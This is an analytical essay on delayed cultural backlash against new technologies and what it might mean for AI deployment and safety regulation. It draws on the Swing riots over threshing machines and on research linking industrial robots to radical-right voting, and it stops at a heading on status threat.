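# Delayed cultural backlash and the deployment of advanced AI

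## What a delayed backlash is and how to recognise one

A delayed cultural backlash is organised political opposition to a technology, beginning years after it became common, among people whose work, family life or standing it has changed. English farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing riots of 1830, long after farmers had started using them. The American parties took opposite sides on abortion some years after the contraceptive pill and legal abortion had become common. Industrial robots, nuclear power and social media have also met opposition, but these cases differ in how late it came and how much of it the technology itself provoked.

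Companies are now putting artificial intelligence (AI) into offices, schools and homes. Forecasters can learn a good deal from a fairly quiet first few years of AI use if opposition to new technologies tends to arrive early or not at all, but very little if it tends to arrive late.

The backlash is called "cultural" because the people behind it may have lost something other than income. Status threat, the sense that one's group or occupation is losing social standing, can prompt a backlash among people whose wages have never fallen.

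### Backlash and other kinds of opposition

In everyday speech, "backlash" means a conservative reaction against liberal change. In *Toward a Theory of Backlash*, Mansbridge and Shames (2008) tried to define the word without ideology. They proposed using it for reactions to a challenge to the status quo that involve coercive power, not genuine persuasion. Under this definition, a group that gets a product banned is part of a backlash, but someone who persuades the neighbours not to buy it isn't.

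Alter and Zürn (2020), in *Theorising backlash politics*, set a stricter three-part test. The opponents must have a retrograde objective, meaning they want to return to an earlier state of affairs, they must have extraordinary goals or use extraordinary tactics, and their cause must have entered mainstream public discourse. The political scientist Johanna Speyer objects that even this test leaves backlash hardly distinguishable from the ordinary contestation of norms.

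The main problem with applying this definition of backlash to technologies is that it requires extraordinary tactics. A county board that votes to ban a type of building is using an ordinary procedure, yet it may stop the technology more effectively than any riot. Without the requirement for extraordinary tactics, backlash can be defined more usefully as organised political opposition that tries to reverse or restrict a change already under way. This definition covers both modest campaigns for an age limit and demands for abolition, so how much opponents ask for should be recorded separately.

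Ordinary disagreement about a technology is not backlash, because it concerns the terms on which the technology is adopted, such as how fast, at whose expense and under what tax. It becomes backlash when people organise to have less of the technology itself. Immediate resistance is not delayed backlash, because it starts while the technology is still rare, often among people who can see exactly which trade it will replace.

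A reaction to an accident is harder to distinguish from a delayed backlash. An explosion or a crash can bring crowds out within a week without a long build-up of grievance. If lawsuits, local votes or campaign groups against the technology existed before the accident, then the accident sped up a backlash that had already begun. If not, people were reacting out of fright, and the reaction may fade.

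Opposition can also precede the change it opposes. David Patternote describes campaigns against "gender" in Bulgaria and Romania that reached full strength in 2018. They looked alike, although the Bulgarian campaign concerned a convention on violence against women and the Romanian one concerned the constitutional definition of marriage. Patternote concludes that the reaction was ready before the action, and that activists in several countries have campaigned to prevent reforms nobody had yet made. Such a movement needs a different explanation from one that forms after people have lived with a machine for twenty years, and researchers can distinguish the two only by checking the dates of the opposition and the change.

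### Four dates and two lags

Four dates are enough to place a case.

- **First use:** the year in which someone first put the technology to practical work, as distinct from inventing it.
- **Wide adoption:** the point at which it has become common among the people or firms that could use it.
- **Organised opposition:** the year in which opponents began to act together through a campaign group, a party platform, a coordinated series of attacks or a ballot measure. Grumbling does not count, and neither does unease in a survey.
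- **First binding restriction:** the first law, court judgment or official decision limiting the technology that people had to obey.

Two intervals follow from them:

opposition lag = year of organised opposition − year of wide adoption

policy lag = year of first binding restriction − year of organised opposition

Suppose a machine comes into use in 1950, most of the firms that could use it have it by 1965, a campaign against it forms in 1980 and a legislature restricts it in 1984. The opposition lag, from widespread adoption to the campaign, is fifteen years, and the policy lag, from the campaign to the restriction, is four. The date of first use isn't used to calculate either lag, but it shows how long the technology took to spread and helps identify immediate resistance. If the campaign had formed in 1955, five years after first use, the opposition lag would be minus ten years.

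These numbers are less exact than they look. There is no exact point at which adoption becomes wide, and moving the threshold from a third of firms to two thirds can shift the lag by a decade. All four dates should come from the same region, because a technology may be everywhere in one and almost absent from the next. If no restriction has followed yet, only the minimum policy lag is known. A movement that has campaigned for six years without a law has a policy lag of at least six years.

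### Why opposition might come late

The oldest common explanation comes from the American sociologist William Ogburn, who coined the term "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922). Ogburn distinguished material culture (tools, machines, buildings) from adaptive culture, the laws, customs and institutions that people form around it. Material culture tends to change first, and harm accumulates until adaptive culture catches up. One of Ogburn's main examples was compensation for industrial accidents. Factory machinery had maimed American workers for decades before most states, starting in about 1911, required employers to compensate them regardless of fault.

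If Ogburn's account fits a case, the people harmed by the technology should react first, and most strongly where they have lived with it longest. Opposition should grow as the damage grows. But Ogburn gave no rule for how long a lag should last, so almost any late law can pass as an example of one. The account can be tested only if someone measures the harm independently of the protest.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people can change a young technology cheaply but cannot foresee which changes it needs. By the time its effects are plain, other investments and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge used the example of the motor car, whose most serious problem, according to a British royal commission in the first decade of the twentieth century, was the dust from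 untarred roads.

Ogburn's and Collingridge's accounts are easy to confuse because both describe a society catching up. In Ogburn's account the harm grows over time, whereas in Collingridge's it may have been there unseen from the start. If Collingridge is right, opposition should follow new evidence of harm, and researchers, officials and newly informed users should be prominent in it. The resulting rules should also be stricter for new installations than for existing ones, which by then are too expensive to remove.

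#### The majority that becomes a minority

Neither account deals much with values. Norris and Inglehart (2019) put them at the centre of *Cultural Backlash*, their attempt to explain votes for Donald Trump, for Brexit and for parties they call authoritarian-populist. They argue that rich Western societies have become more socially liberal since about 1970, in a "silent revolution", as younger and better-educated generations replaced older ones. In the chapter *The Backlash Against the Silent Revolution*, they describe a tipping point. Social conservatives tolerate the change while they are still the majority. When they find that they have become a minority, or are about to, they feel like strangers in their own country and turn to leaders who promise to restore the old order.

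Norris and Inglehart calculate that by 2012, Europeans born before 1965 (the interwar and Baby Boom generations) had become a minority of adults, though still a bare majority of voters because young people vote less. They expect the backlash to come from older people, white men, rural communities and people without degrees. It can target lower-status groups, such as immigrants, or higher-status ones, such as academics and journalists. The blame can therefore be misplaced, with people holding someone or something else responsible for losses that a technology caused.

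Their theory is about values, so it applies to a technology only if that technology helped change the norms. That is plausible for contraception but much less so for a reactor. Where it is true, the theory makes the unusually definite prediction that the timing of a backlash should depend on the population's age structure, regardless of the amount of harm, and that the backlash should weaken as the older generations die.

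The main objection comes from the political scientist Armin Schäfer, who reran much of the analysis and found that the generations hardly disagree. Norris and Inglehart had standardised their survey answers so that the average became zero. Groups slightly below average therefore get negative scores and groups slightly above it get positive ones, which makes small differences look like a division into two camps. On the original five-point scale, every generation, including the oldest, agreed on average that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. On Norris and Inglehart's own scale of authoritarian values, from 0 to 100, the estimates fall only from 69.3 for the interwar generation to 62.9 for Millennials (born 1980 to 1996), and every generation is above the midpoint.

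The voting results weakened Norris and Inglehart's argument more. In their own models, Millennials scored 4.29 points out of 100 higher than the interwar generation on voting for populist parties. Schäfer then used newer data and singled out parties that were both authoritarian and populist, which the original analysis had not done. The generations barely differed in their support for these parties. With Norris and Inglehart's control variables added, each younger generation was more likely than the one before it to vote for them. Opposition to immigration still predicted these votes, but general authoritarian values did not.

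Norris and Inglehart do not appear to have published a reply. Cortez (2025), in *Populism and Perception*, partly defends their theory, accepting much of Schäfer's criticism but arguing that the backlash is real and that the people in it are more varied than the theory assumed. Cortez interviewed young French supporters of the radical-right candidate Éric Zemmour, many of them students at elite institutions, who felt alienated by what they saw as the progressive moralism of their universities. Interviews with people who already support a candidate cannot show how common such feelings are. The defence also gives up the part of the theory that matters most for timing, because if twenty-year-olds at the best universities can join the backlash, the moment when older people lose their majority no longer explains when it happens.

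Later work supports the same conclusion. In *How the Cultural Backlash Fails*, Kloetzer used the European Values Study to test for a link between social conservatism and radical-right voting. Where progressive values had spread widely, as the theory requires, the evidence for a backlash was mostly weak or missing. Where the link did appear, conservative values were still the national norm, so the majority had not tipped towards progressive values. *The Cultural Origins of Populism* (2025), published in the *Journal of Politics*, gives the theory a little more support, but finds a generational divide in values relevant only in specific cases. The tipping point is best treated as a hypothesis to test in each case.

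#### Leaders who wake a dormant grievance

All three accounts so far begin with ordinary people who have had enough, but Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Elite Mobilization*, begin with organisations. They define "backlash" as a large, negative and enduring shift in public opinion after an event that threatens the status quo, and they argue that opposition to gay rights in the United States has mostly not met that definition. In their account, leaders and donors who already opposed gay rights used new rulings and laws to raise money and rouse supporters who already agreed with them.

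Bishin and colleagues tested a case that journalists had treated as a textbook backlash. In April 2009 the Iowa Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage, and in November 2010 Iowans voted three of its justices out of office, the first time any justice had lost in 48 years of these elections. Bishin and colleagues reasoned that a popular uprising would draw many small donations from inside the state, while a campaign by elites would draw a few large ones from outside.

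Nobody publicly tied the ruling to the justices' election until August 2010, sixteen months after the ruling, when a candidate who had just lost the Republican primary for governor launched a campaign against the justices. The campaign received six contributions totalling $990,851, with about 1 per cent of the money coming from Iowa. In the same election, the successful challenger for governor had 13,995 donors, who gave $630 on average.

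The voting records fit as well. The judges' names were on the back of the ballot, and many voters normally skip them. In 2002, about 405,000 more Iowans voted for governor than on whether to keep Justice Michael Streit. In 2010, after advertisements told religious conservatives to turn the ballot over, the gap fell to about 149,000. The gap shrank most in counties with many evangelical church members and showed no relation to general turnout. Meanwhile, support for same-sex marriage in Iowa rose from 26.8 per cent to about 36 per cent by March 2011.

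This is good evidence about who organised and paid for the campaign. It is weaker evidence about whether the organisers were necessary, partly because the voting data describe counties and not individuals. Also, only about 27 per cent of Iowans had agreed with the court, so the campaign could draw on a lot of existing disapproval. The donors did not create that disapproval, but it seems to have been dormant, since for more than a year it had not led to anyone's removal from office.

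Iowa does count as a backlash under the broader definition given earlier, which requires organised opposition but not a change of opinion. Under that definition, elite mobilisation is an explanation of how a backlash starts. It implies that the timing should depend on elections, court rulings and the needs of organisations, and that public opinion may hardly move.

| Explanation | Who reacts | When | What would count against it |
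|---|---|---|---|
| Harm accumulates (Ogburn) | People who bear the harm, above all where exposure is longest | As measured damage mounts | Opposition is strongest where few people have lost anything |
| Effects come to light late (Collingridge) | People who learn of the effects, including researchers and officials | After new evidence, once the technology is hard to remove | Opponents already knew of the effects before wide adoption |
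| A majority becomes a minority (Norris and Inglehart) | Older, rural and less-educated people | As their share of the population nears half | The young lead, or the balance of generations has not shifted |
| Leaders wake a dormant grievance (Bishin and colleagues) | Organisations and donors, then followers who already agree | Around elections, rulings and chances to raise money | Opinion turns sharply before anyone campaigns |

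More than one row can apply to the same case. Damage may build up for years, as Ogburn described, but have no political effect until a candidate needs an issue. The order of events then matters more than choosing a single row, and a history that records only the year of the protest will leave that order out.

### Salience, elite cues and polarisation

Iowa also shows why polls can mislead. People's opinion on an issue is different from its salience, which is how much it matters to them compared with other issues. A voter can dislike a technology for twenty years without ever voting on that basis. Good Authority, a political science site, describes research by Danieli and co-authors on right-wing populist parties. It found that voters' attitudes on questions such as immigration had not changed but had come to matter more in their choice of party, particularly among men, older people, rural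 voters and people with less formal education. These include some of the groups that Norris and Inglehart expected to react, but their priorities changed rather than their values.

An elite cue is a signal from party leaders or other prominent figures about which side of an issue their supporters belong on. Cues have the most effect when people know little about a subject and have no settled view of it. The instruction to turn over the ballot was a very simple cue to sympathetic voters that the judges' election, which many of them would have skipped, was their concern.

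Polarisation is a growing gap between parties on an issue, among their politicians, their voters or both. It can happen without changing the national average. If 60 per cent of each of two equally large parties favour a law, and a few years later 80 per cent of one and 40 per cent of the other do, overall support is still 60 per cent, but the law may now be impossible to pass. Politicians can also polarise well before their voters do, and a later gap among voters may then be a response to cues from politicians.

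### Three effects a backlash could have on AI

A backlash against AI could slow deployment, meaning that companies would put fewer systems to use, or do so later, than they otherwise would have. The most direct way to do this is a moratorium, or temporary ban, usually on building data centres, the large computing sites that train and run AI models. Counting bans is not enough to show that a backlash has slowed deployment, because a developer refused permission in one county may build in the next, and shortages of chips or electricity can delay a project that nobody opposed.

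A delayed backlash could also redirect regulation. AI safety governance consists of laws, standards and commitments meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, such as testing, audits and incident reports. Few voters experience that kind of harm in daily life, but many deal with electricity bills, worries about jobs and children's use of chatbots. Legislators who respond to public anger may spend their limited time on those issues instead. Or the anger may help pass safety provisions that would never have passed alone. Evidence for either outcome would come from the content of bills and from what their sponsors dropped or added as opposition grew.

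A backlash could also divide the parties, making support for AI safety rules a mark of belonging to one of them. Whether it does depends less on how many people are angry than on which leaders take up the anger first and whether their rivals feel obliged to take the other side. A party split could stall safety law for years while companies deploy AI as fast as before, whereas opposition that both parties share could hold up construction.

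## Threshing machines and the Swing riots, 1786 to 1832

Before threshing machines, English farm labourers threshed wheat by hand, beating the cut stalks with a flail, a stick with a second stick hanging from its end, until the grain came loose. The job lasted most of the winter, when farms had little other work. Caprettini and Voth (2020) write in *Rage against the Machines* that threshing provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. They cite a Canterbury landowner whose parish had 23 barns, no threshing machines, and enough threshing to employ at least fifteen men until May.

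The Scottish millwright Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786. Early machines were expensive and unreliable, so farmers adopted them slowly at first, then faster after 1810 as prices fell and the machines improved. The *General Views of Agriculture*, a series of official county surveys, hardly mentioned threshing machines before 1800. By 1810 every volume had a chapter on them.

In *Rage Against the Machines*, a longer manuscript of the same paper, Caprettini and Voth (2019) used those chapters to estimate how much labour the machines saved. They found enough detail on 28 machines. The 24 horse-powered machines threshed about five times as much wheat per worker as a flail, and the three water-powered ones about ten times as much. The only hand-powered machine saved no labour. The sample is tiny, but even if horse-powered machines only tripled a worker's output, they would eliminate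 two thirds of the threshing work. Most of the remaining work went to women and boys, who earned less than men, and the machines created no skilled jobs for the men they replaced.

The effect on employment was seasonal. In 574 parishes with usable returns in the 1834 report of a royal commission on poor relief, unemployment was on average 5.5 percentage points higher in winter than in summer. Each machine on record went with about two more points of difference, and machines had no effect on summer unemployment. (In their text, Caprettini and Voth present 5.5 and 7.6 per cent as rates of winter unemployment in parishes without and with machines. Their own summary table gives an average winter rate of 12.8 per cent, so these figures must be the gap between the seasons.)

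### The riots and their timing

Riots broke out in Kent in August 1830 and spread quickly. By the end of 1832 there had been more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, though the most violent period was over by the spring of 1831. Labourers and village craftsmen burned barns and ricks, attacked officials and sent threatening letters, some in the name of an imaginary "Captain Swing". In the second half of 1830 alone they attacked 514 threshing machines, about a sixth of all incidents.

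Threshing machines were only one of the labourers' troubles. The weather had been bad and the harvest poor, and many had lost the use of common land over the previous decades. News had also arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium. Some rioters threatened Irish labourers who had come looking for farm work, so some blame was misplaced even here. But a man who had lost his winter work to a threshing machine knew which barn it was in and could break it. Blame was less direct in the areas that lost work to industrial robots, where votes moved towards the radical right.

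The riots came 44 years after first use, but the opposition lag is measured from wide adoption, which is hard to date. Caprettini and Voth found a record of a machine in only 5.3 per cent of parishes, but their records miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and newspaper advertisements had mentioned a machine in only 36 of them, or 11 per cent. If advertisements missed the same share of parishes with machines everywhere, the 466 parishes with an advertisement would imply about 4,100 with machines, or roughly four parishes in ten. On that rough guess, threshing machines became common between 1810 and 1830, and the opposition lag was between zero and twenty years.

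Caprettini and Voth searched newspapers from before 1830 and found 610 cases of arson and 69 attacks on machines of any kind. In the 1800s and 1810s, parishes with threshing machines had no more of this unrest than other parishes. They had more in the 1820s, and more still in 1830 to 1832. Ogburn's account of accumulating harm would predict this sequence, although the harvest and the news from abroad may explain why the riots broke out in 1830 and not in 1827.

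The Luddites, textile workers who broke machines in the Midlands and the north of England between 1811 and 1816, generally reacted sooner. In Yorkshire, croppers, skilled men who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, attacked shearing frames while mill owners were still installing them. They knew which trade the frames would replace, and that trade was already well organised, so they resisted immediately. The Nottinghamshire knitters fit this pattern less well. The stocking frame was a sixteenth-century invention, and they objected mainly to employers who used it to make shoddy goods at low rates of pay. In 1812 Parliament responded by making frame-breaking punishable by death.

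### Did the machines cause the riots?

For a long time historians could only list the possible causes of the Swing riots, but Caprettini and Voth tried to measure one, the threshing machine. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, published between January 1800 and July 1830, for the words "threshing machine". Most of the 549 advertisements they found offered a farm for sale or lease with a machine among its assets. They added the machines listed in the *General Views* and matched the combined records to a database of riots that local historians had compiled from court records and newspapers. The resulting dataset covers 9,674 parishes.

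The chance of at least one riot was 26.1 per cent in parishes with a threshing machine on record and 13.6 per cent in parishes without one. In a simple regression that compares parishes with similar population density, shares of farm workers and distances from the first riot, each machine is associated with 0.39 extra riots. This is a large effect, since the average parish had 0.31 riots. About three quarters of the extra incidents were not attacks on threshing machines, which suggests that the machines contributed to a general anger.

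This kind of comparison can mislead. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected unrest, which would make the comparison understate how much machines provoked it. Or another factor, such as harsh employers, may have led to both the use of machines and the riots.

#### Heavy soil as an instrumental variable

Caprettini and Voth dealt with this by using an instrumental variable, which is something that affects how much of the suspected cause each place gets but has no other way of affecting the outcome. A lottery for free threshing machines would have been ideal, because the winning parishes would have differed from the losing ones only by luck. There was no such lottery, so they used soil as their instrument.

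Early machines could thresh only wheat at a profit, since oats and barley were cheaper to thresh by hand. Britain's heavy clay soils hold water, which made wheat harder to grow, so farmers on clay had less use for a machine. Parishes that were entirely clay had about half as many machines as parishes with no clay. Riots could not change the soil, so farmers' fear of riots cannot explain any link between clay and riots.

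The calculation has three steps. First, going from no heavy soil to all heavy soil lowers the number of recorded machines per parish by 0.034. Second, the same change lowers the number of riots per parish by 0.218. Third, if soil affected riots only through machines, the fall in machines must account for the whole fall in riots:

riots per machine = −0.218 ÷ −0.034 ≈ 6.4

The appendix to the 2019 manuscript contains several variations on this estimate. The ranges in the table follow from the standard errors that Caprettini and Voth report.

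| Method | Extra riots per recorded machine | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Simple regression | 0.39 | 0.25 to 0.53 |
| Heavy soil as instrument | 6.4 | 3.2 to 9.5 |
| The same, allowing for similarity between parishes up to 100 km apart | 6.4 | 0.4 to 12.4 |
| The same, comparing parishes only within a county | 4.4 | 1.1 to 7.8 |
| The same, counting only riots up to April 1831 | 4.9 | 2.4 to 7.5 |

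#### Why the estimates differ, and which to trust

The larger estimate is about sixteen times the smaller one. Caprettini and Voth think the simple regression's estimate is too low, partly because of the farmers' caution and partly because they could not observe every machine. A parish with an unrecorded machine is counted as having none, so its riots inflate the measured riot rate for parishes without machines.

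But missing machines also inflate the larger estimate, a point the paper does not discuss. If the records catch only about one machine in nine, as the figure of 11 per cent suggests, the real difference between clay and other parishes was about 0.3 machines, not the recorded 0.034. Dividing 0.218 by 0.3 gives about 0.7 riots per machine, much closer to the simple regression. The figure of 6.4 is riots per *recorded* machine, so it does not mean there were six riots for every thresher in England.

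The larger estimate, 6.4 riots per machine, is also too high as an average for all machines. At that rate, the roughly 600 machines in the data would account for more than 3,800 riots, but only about 3,000 took place in these parishes. Allowing for unrecorded machines doesn't close the gap, because it lowers the effect per machine and raises the number of machines in the same proportion. The method measures the effect of machines bought because the land suited wheat, and those may have caused more riots than others.

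The other weak point is the assumption that soil affected rioting only through threshing machines. Caprettini and Voth checked this fairly thoroughly. Clay parishes resembled other parishes in their spending on poor relief, population density, occupations and unrest before 1830. They calculate that a separate effect of soil would have to make up about three quarters of the link between soil and riots before their result stopped being statistically significant, which they consider unlikely. However, 1830 followed a poor harvest, and a bad year for wheat would hurt labourers most in the places that grew it. Comparisons with calmer years could not detect this effect, and Caprettini and Voth controlled for the weather of 1830 only in their simple regressions.

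I trust the direction of the effect but not its size. The link between machines and riots holds when Caprettini and Voth leave out either Wales or towns, compare parishes only within the same county, or match each parish that had a machine to its nearest neighbours without one. Threshing machines very probably caused a substantial part of the rioting, but we can't tell from these data whether that part was a fifth of the rioting or most of it.

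### Common land and jobs in town

Threshing machines provoked more rioting where enclosure had converted more common land into private fields. Labourers had often kept a cow or some sheep on the common, and those who lost access to it depended almost entirely on wages. In the 2019 manuscript, each recorded machine was associated with 0.62 extra riots in the most enclosed parishes and 0.22 in the rest. Caprettini and Voth report the same pattern in the published paper, using slightly different dates for enclosure.

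Jobs in nearby towns weakened the link between threshing machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth measured each parish's distance from the closest of fifteen manufacturing centres, such as Manchester, Leeds and Birmingham. Each machine was associated with 0.54 more riots in the more distant half of parishes and 0.17 more in the nearer half. They explain this with the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" (leaving) and "voice" (protesting). Threshers who could find work in a nearby town had less reason to stay and riot.

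In Caprettini and Voth's table, parishes in the half nearer to manufacturing centres averaged 0.307 riots and those in the more distant half averaged 0.308, although they write that parishes close to these centres saw fewer protests. The two halves differed in how strongly threshing machines were associated with riots. These comparisons rest on simple regressions, because the soil method is too weak in half the sample, and Caprettini and Voth call them suggestive. Nearness to a town may also be a proxy for something else, such as higher farm wages.

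In an American Economic Association feature, Voth argued that support for people who lose out becomes more important as technology destroys more jobs. That may well be right, but the evidence from 1830 concerns alternative employment and access to land. Caprettini and Voth did not have the data to test how far discontent with poor relief contributed to the riots.

### What the riots changed

The government sent in the army, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the authorities later commuted. The Whigs, the more reform-minded of the two main parliamentary factions, took office in November 1830 and carried out much of the repression, with the tacit support of their Tory opponents. Both factions consisted largely of landowners and other wealthy men, and neither wanted labourers destroying property.

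They disagreed about reforming Parliament. At most 3 per cent of the English population could vote, local patrons controlled many seats, and most of the growing industrial cities had no seats of their own. The Whigs wanted to give seats to those cities and votes to more property owners. In March 1831 their reform bill passed a vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. The prime minister, Earl Grey, then asked the king to dissolve Parliament, and the Whigs comfortably won the election of April to June 1831, which was in effect a referendum on reform.

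Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether the Swing riots helped the Whigs and their Radical allies in the 1831 election. For each of the 244 English constituencies, they counted the riots within ten kilometres and compared the share of seats the alliance won in 1831 with its share in 1830, before most of the rioting. Constituencies with more riots nearby moved further towards reform. The riots did not predict the 1830 results, which makes it less likely that the riots simply happened in places that already leaned towards the Whigs.

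In the simple version of this comparison, the riots explain about half of the increase in the reformers' share of seats. Aidt and Franck also used travel time by road from Sevenoaks in Kent as an instrumental variable, because the riots had spread outwards along the roads. Their estimates from this method and from matching similar constituencies were two to five times as large, enough to explain the whole increase. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, attributed the gap between the simple and instrumental estimates to a modelling error, Aidt and Franck's assumption that each additional riot had the same effect wherever it happened. The estimate of about half is therefore safer.

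Aidt and Franck attribute the shift to fear of revolution, which they think led voters who had seen riots at first hand to accept a limited reform. Their data show where votes moved but not why, and some voters may have blamed the Tories for letting the countryside get into such a state. The Whig leaders had already wanted reform for years, so the riots did not put it on the agenda. After the House of Lords rejected the bill, it took another wave of unrest, this time in the cities, to get it through. The Great Reform Act became law in June 1832 and roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4 and 6 per cent of the English population, but farm labourers still could not vote.

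The Act did nothing about threshing machines either, and Parliament passed no other law against them, so the case has no first binding restriction from which to calculate a policy lag. The riots could still have slowed mechanisation by frightening farmers and inventors. In the abstract of an early draft, the discussion paper *Rage Against the Machines* (2017, last revised October 2019), Caprettini and Voth stated that adoption and patenting slowed "for decades" in the areas affected by the riots.

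The claim appears in neither the manuscript of December 2019 nor the published paper of 2020, and neither tests it. Caprettini and Voth give no reason for dropping it. Lack of space is not a convincing explanation, because the manuscript's appendix runs to more than forty pages. The omission does not prove that farmers kept buying machines at the old rate, but anyone who cites the Swing riots as proof that a violent backlash can hold back a technology for decades is relying on a result that Caprettini and Voth left out of the final paper.

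## Industrial robots and votes for the radical right

Industrial robots are machines that a factory can reprogram for different tasks, such as welding, assembly and packing. General Motors began using the first one in 1961, but the number in rich countries rose steeply only from the mid-1990s. *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) reviews research on how robots affected the labour market. In the United States, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that each extra robot reduced local employment by about six jobs, with the largest losses among men and people without degrees. In Germany, new service jobs made up for the lost factory jobs, but young people found fewer openings in manufacturing.

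Workers did not smash the robots, and no large movement formed to ban them. Over the same period, more Europeans voted for radical-right parties such as the French National Front and the Sweden Democrats, which campaign mainly on immigration and national identity.

Anelli and colleagues suggest how robots could have contributed to those votes. People who lose a good factory job, or never get one, tend to trust the government and the established parties less. Radical-right parties offer a clear alternative and promise to protect workers and take back control from distant forces. That promise covers trade, immigration and technology, so voters can accept it without deciding which of them caused their job loss. Some of these parties have proposed taxing firms that install robots, but opposition to immigration has been a much larger part of their appeal.

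### Measuring exposure to robots

A person's current job is a poor guide to whether robots have harmed them. Suppose a robot replaces a worker in a car plant, who then finds a worse-paid job cleaning a fast-food restaurant. Robots are bad at cleaning restaurants, so a measure based on current jobs would count this worker as safe. It would also miss the unemployed, and young people who would have gone to work in the plant a generation earlier.

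In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) avoided this problem by estimating which job each voter would probably have had before robot adoption. They studied 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. Their 2019 working paper sets out the calculation in three steps.

1. They used labour force surveys from the early 1990s to estimate how age, gender, education and region affected a person's chance of working in each occupation. They then applied these estimates to people who had answered the European Social Survey in later years.
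2. They multiplied each of those chances by a score for how easily machines could do the occupation, and added up the results. The main scores came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who had estimated them from expert judgements and from how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each job needs.
3. They multiplied the total by the percentage growth in the country's stock of robots over the two years before the election.

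As a formula:

exposure = growth in the country's robots × sum over occupations of (chance of having the occupation × its automatability)

Based on employment patterns in the early 1990s, a hypothetical voter would have had a 60 per cent chance of assembly work, with an automatability of 0.9, and a 40 per cent chance of care work, with an automatability of 0.2. The weighted average is 0.62. A second hypothetical voter, a graduate from the same town, would have had a 10 per cent chance of assembly work and a 90 per cent chance of care work, for an average of 0.27. If the country's stock of robots grew by 10 per cent, their exposures would be 0.062 and 0.027.

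Anelli and colleagues compared voters within the same country and election, and used robot adoption in other European countries as an instrumental variable. The working paper's main estimate is 0.552, so the difference of 0.035 between the two invented voters would make the non-graduate about 1.9 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right.

### How large the effect was

According to Bocconi University, where all three researchers are professors, the published paper estimates that a voter more exposed than three quarters of the sample was 3.5 percentage points more likely to choose the radical right than a voter more exposed than only one quarter. The difference is large given that average support for these parties in the sample was about 5 per cent. In the north of France in 2002, where exposure was especially unequal, the gap between the most and least exposed voters reached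 6.5 points.

More exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract, more likely to find their household income insufficient, and less satisfied with how democracy worked. They voted less for the pro-trade left and the liberal right. In the working paper, exposure had no clear effect on votes for the protectionist left. This is surprising because other research finds that people in automatable jobs want more redistribution.

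Anelli and colleagues offer several reasons why the left did not benefit. Mainstream left and right parties had moved closer together on welfare, and after the financial crisis promises of compensation were harder to believe. Automation also shrank the trade unions that had tied factory workers to the left. The union explanation was still a conjecture when the paper came out, and the researchers told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that they were collecting data on union membership by industry and region to test it.

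The estimate has a weakness that data on other countries' robots cannot fix. Within one election, the pace of robot adoption is the same for everyone in the country, so voters' exposure differs only because of their age, gender, education and region. Men without degrees may vote for the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots, and the basic model in the working paper has no separate term to account for them.

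Anelli and colleagues tried to rule this out. When they added occupational class and answers about personal values, including attitudes to gay rights, the estimate fell from 0.552 to 0.420 but stayed well above zero. The published version also controls for nativism, status threat, cultural traditionalism and globalisation. Regional election results provide separate support, because exposure in that analysis is based on each region's industries rather than its voters' education. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely regions differ) in robot exposure raised the radical-right share by 1.8 points, from an average of 5.7 per cent. Robots probably pushed votes to the right, but some of the 3.5-point gap may be the usual difference between graduates and other voters.

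### Did robots decide the 2016 American election?

In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) asked whether robots had helped Donald Trump win the 2016 election, although he barely mentioned technology in his campaign. For each local labour market, they estimated how many robots per thousand workers its industries had added between 2011 and 2015. They compared these estimates with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties.

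Without controls, each additional robot per thousand workers was associated with an extra Republican gain of 2.0 percentage points. The figure fell to 0.5 points when Frey and colleagues compared only counties in the same state and controlled for demographics, manufacturing, Chinese imports and other local conditions. Their preferred estimate, which uses each area's industries in 1980 as an instrument, was 1.3 points. Using robot adoption in Europe as the instrument instead gave 6.8 points, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero.

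Frey and colleagues used the estimate of 1.3 to calculate what would have happened if exposure to robots had grown less. The last column of the table shows their results scaled down to match the smaller estimate of 0.5.

| | Actual result | 10% less exposure | 75% less | 95% less | 95% less, smaller estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Trump by 0.22 points | Clinton by 0.20 | Clinton by 2.92 | Clinton by 3.75 | Clinton by about 1.4 |
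| Wisconsin | Trump by 0.76 | Trump by 0.66 | Clinton by 0.05 | Clinton by 0.26 | Trump by about 0.3 |
| Pennsylvania | Trump by 0.72 | Trump by 0.64 | Trump by 0.15 | Clinton by 0.01 | Trump by about 0.4 |
| Trump's electoral votes (270 needed) | 306 | 290 | 280 | 260 | 290 |

Frey and colleagues conclude that Hillary Clinton would have won if exposure to robots had not grown. This conclusion depends entirely on Pennsylvania, which Clinton wins only when almost all the growth in robots is removed. Even then, her margin is 0.01 points, or a few hundred votes out of about six million. The 95 per cent range around the estimate of 1.3 runs from about 0.6 to 2.1, and if the true value is even 2 or 3 per cent below 1.3, Trump keeps Pennsylvania and the presidency.

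The calculation would be unreliable even with a more precise estimate. Comparing counties can show that Trump gained more ground where there were more new robots, but not how the whole country would have voted without them. Without robots, some factories might have closed or moved abroad, and both campaigns would have adapted to a different electorate. Carmakers also use more robots than any other industry, so a county's exposure to robots partly reflects whether it makes cars. Voters in car-making counties may have liked Trump's promises on trade regardless of robots. The county results are decent evidence that robots helped Trump, but much weaker evidence that they decided the election. Three states were so close that almost any factor that moved one voter in a hundred could have changed the outcome.

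### Status threat and misplaced blame

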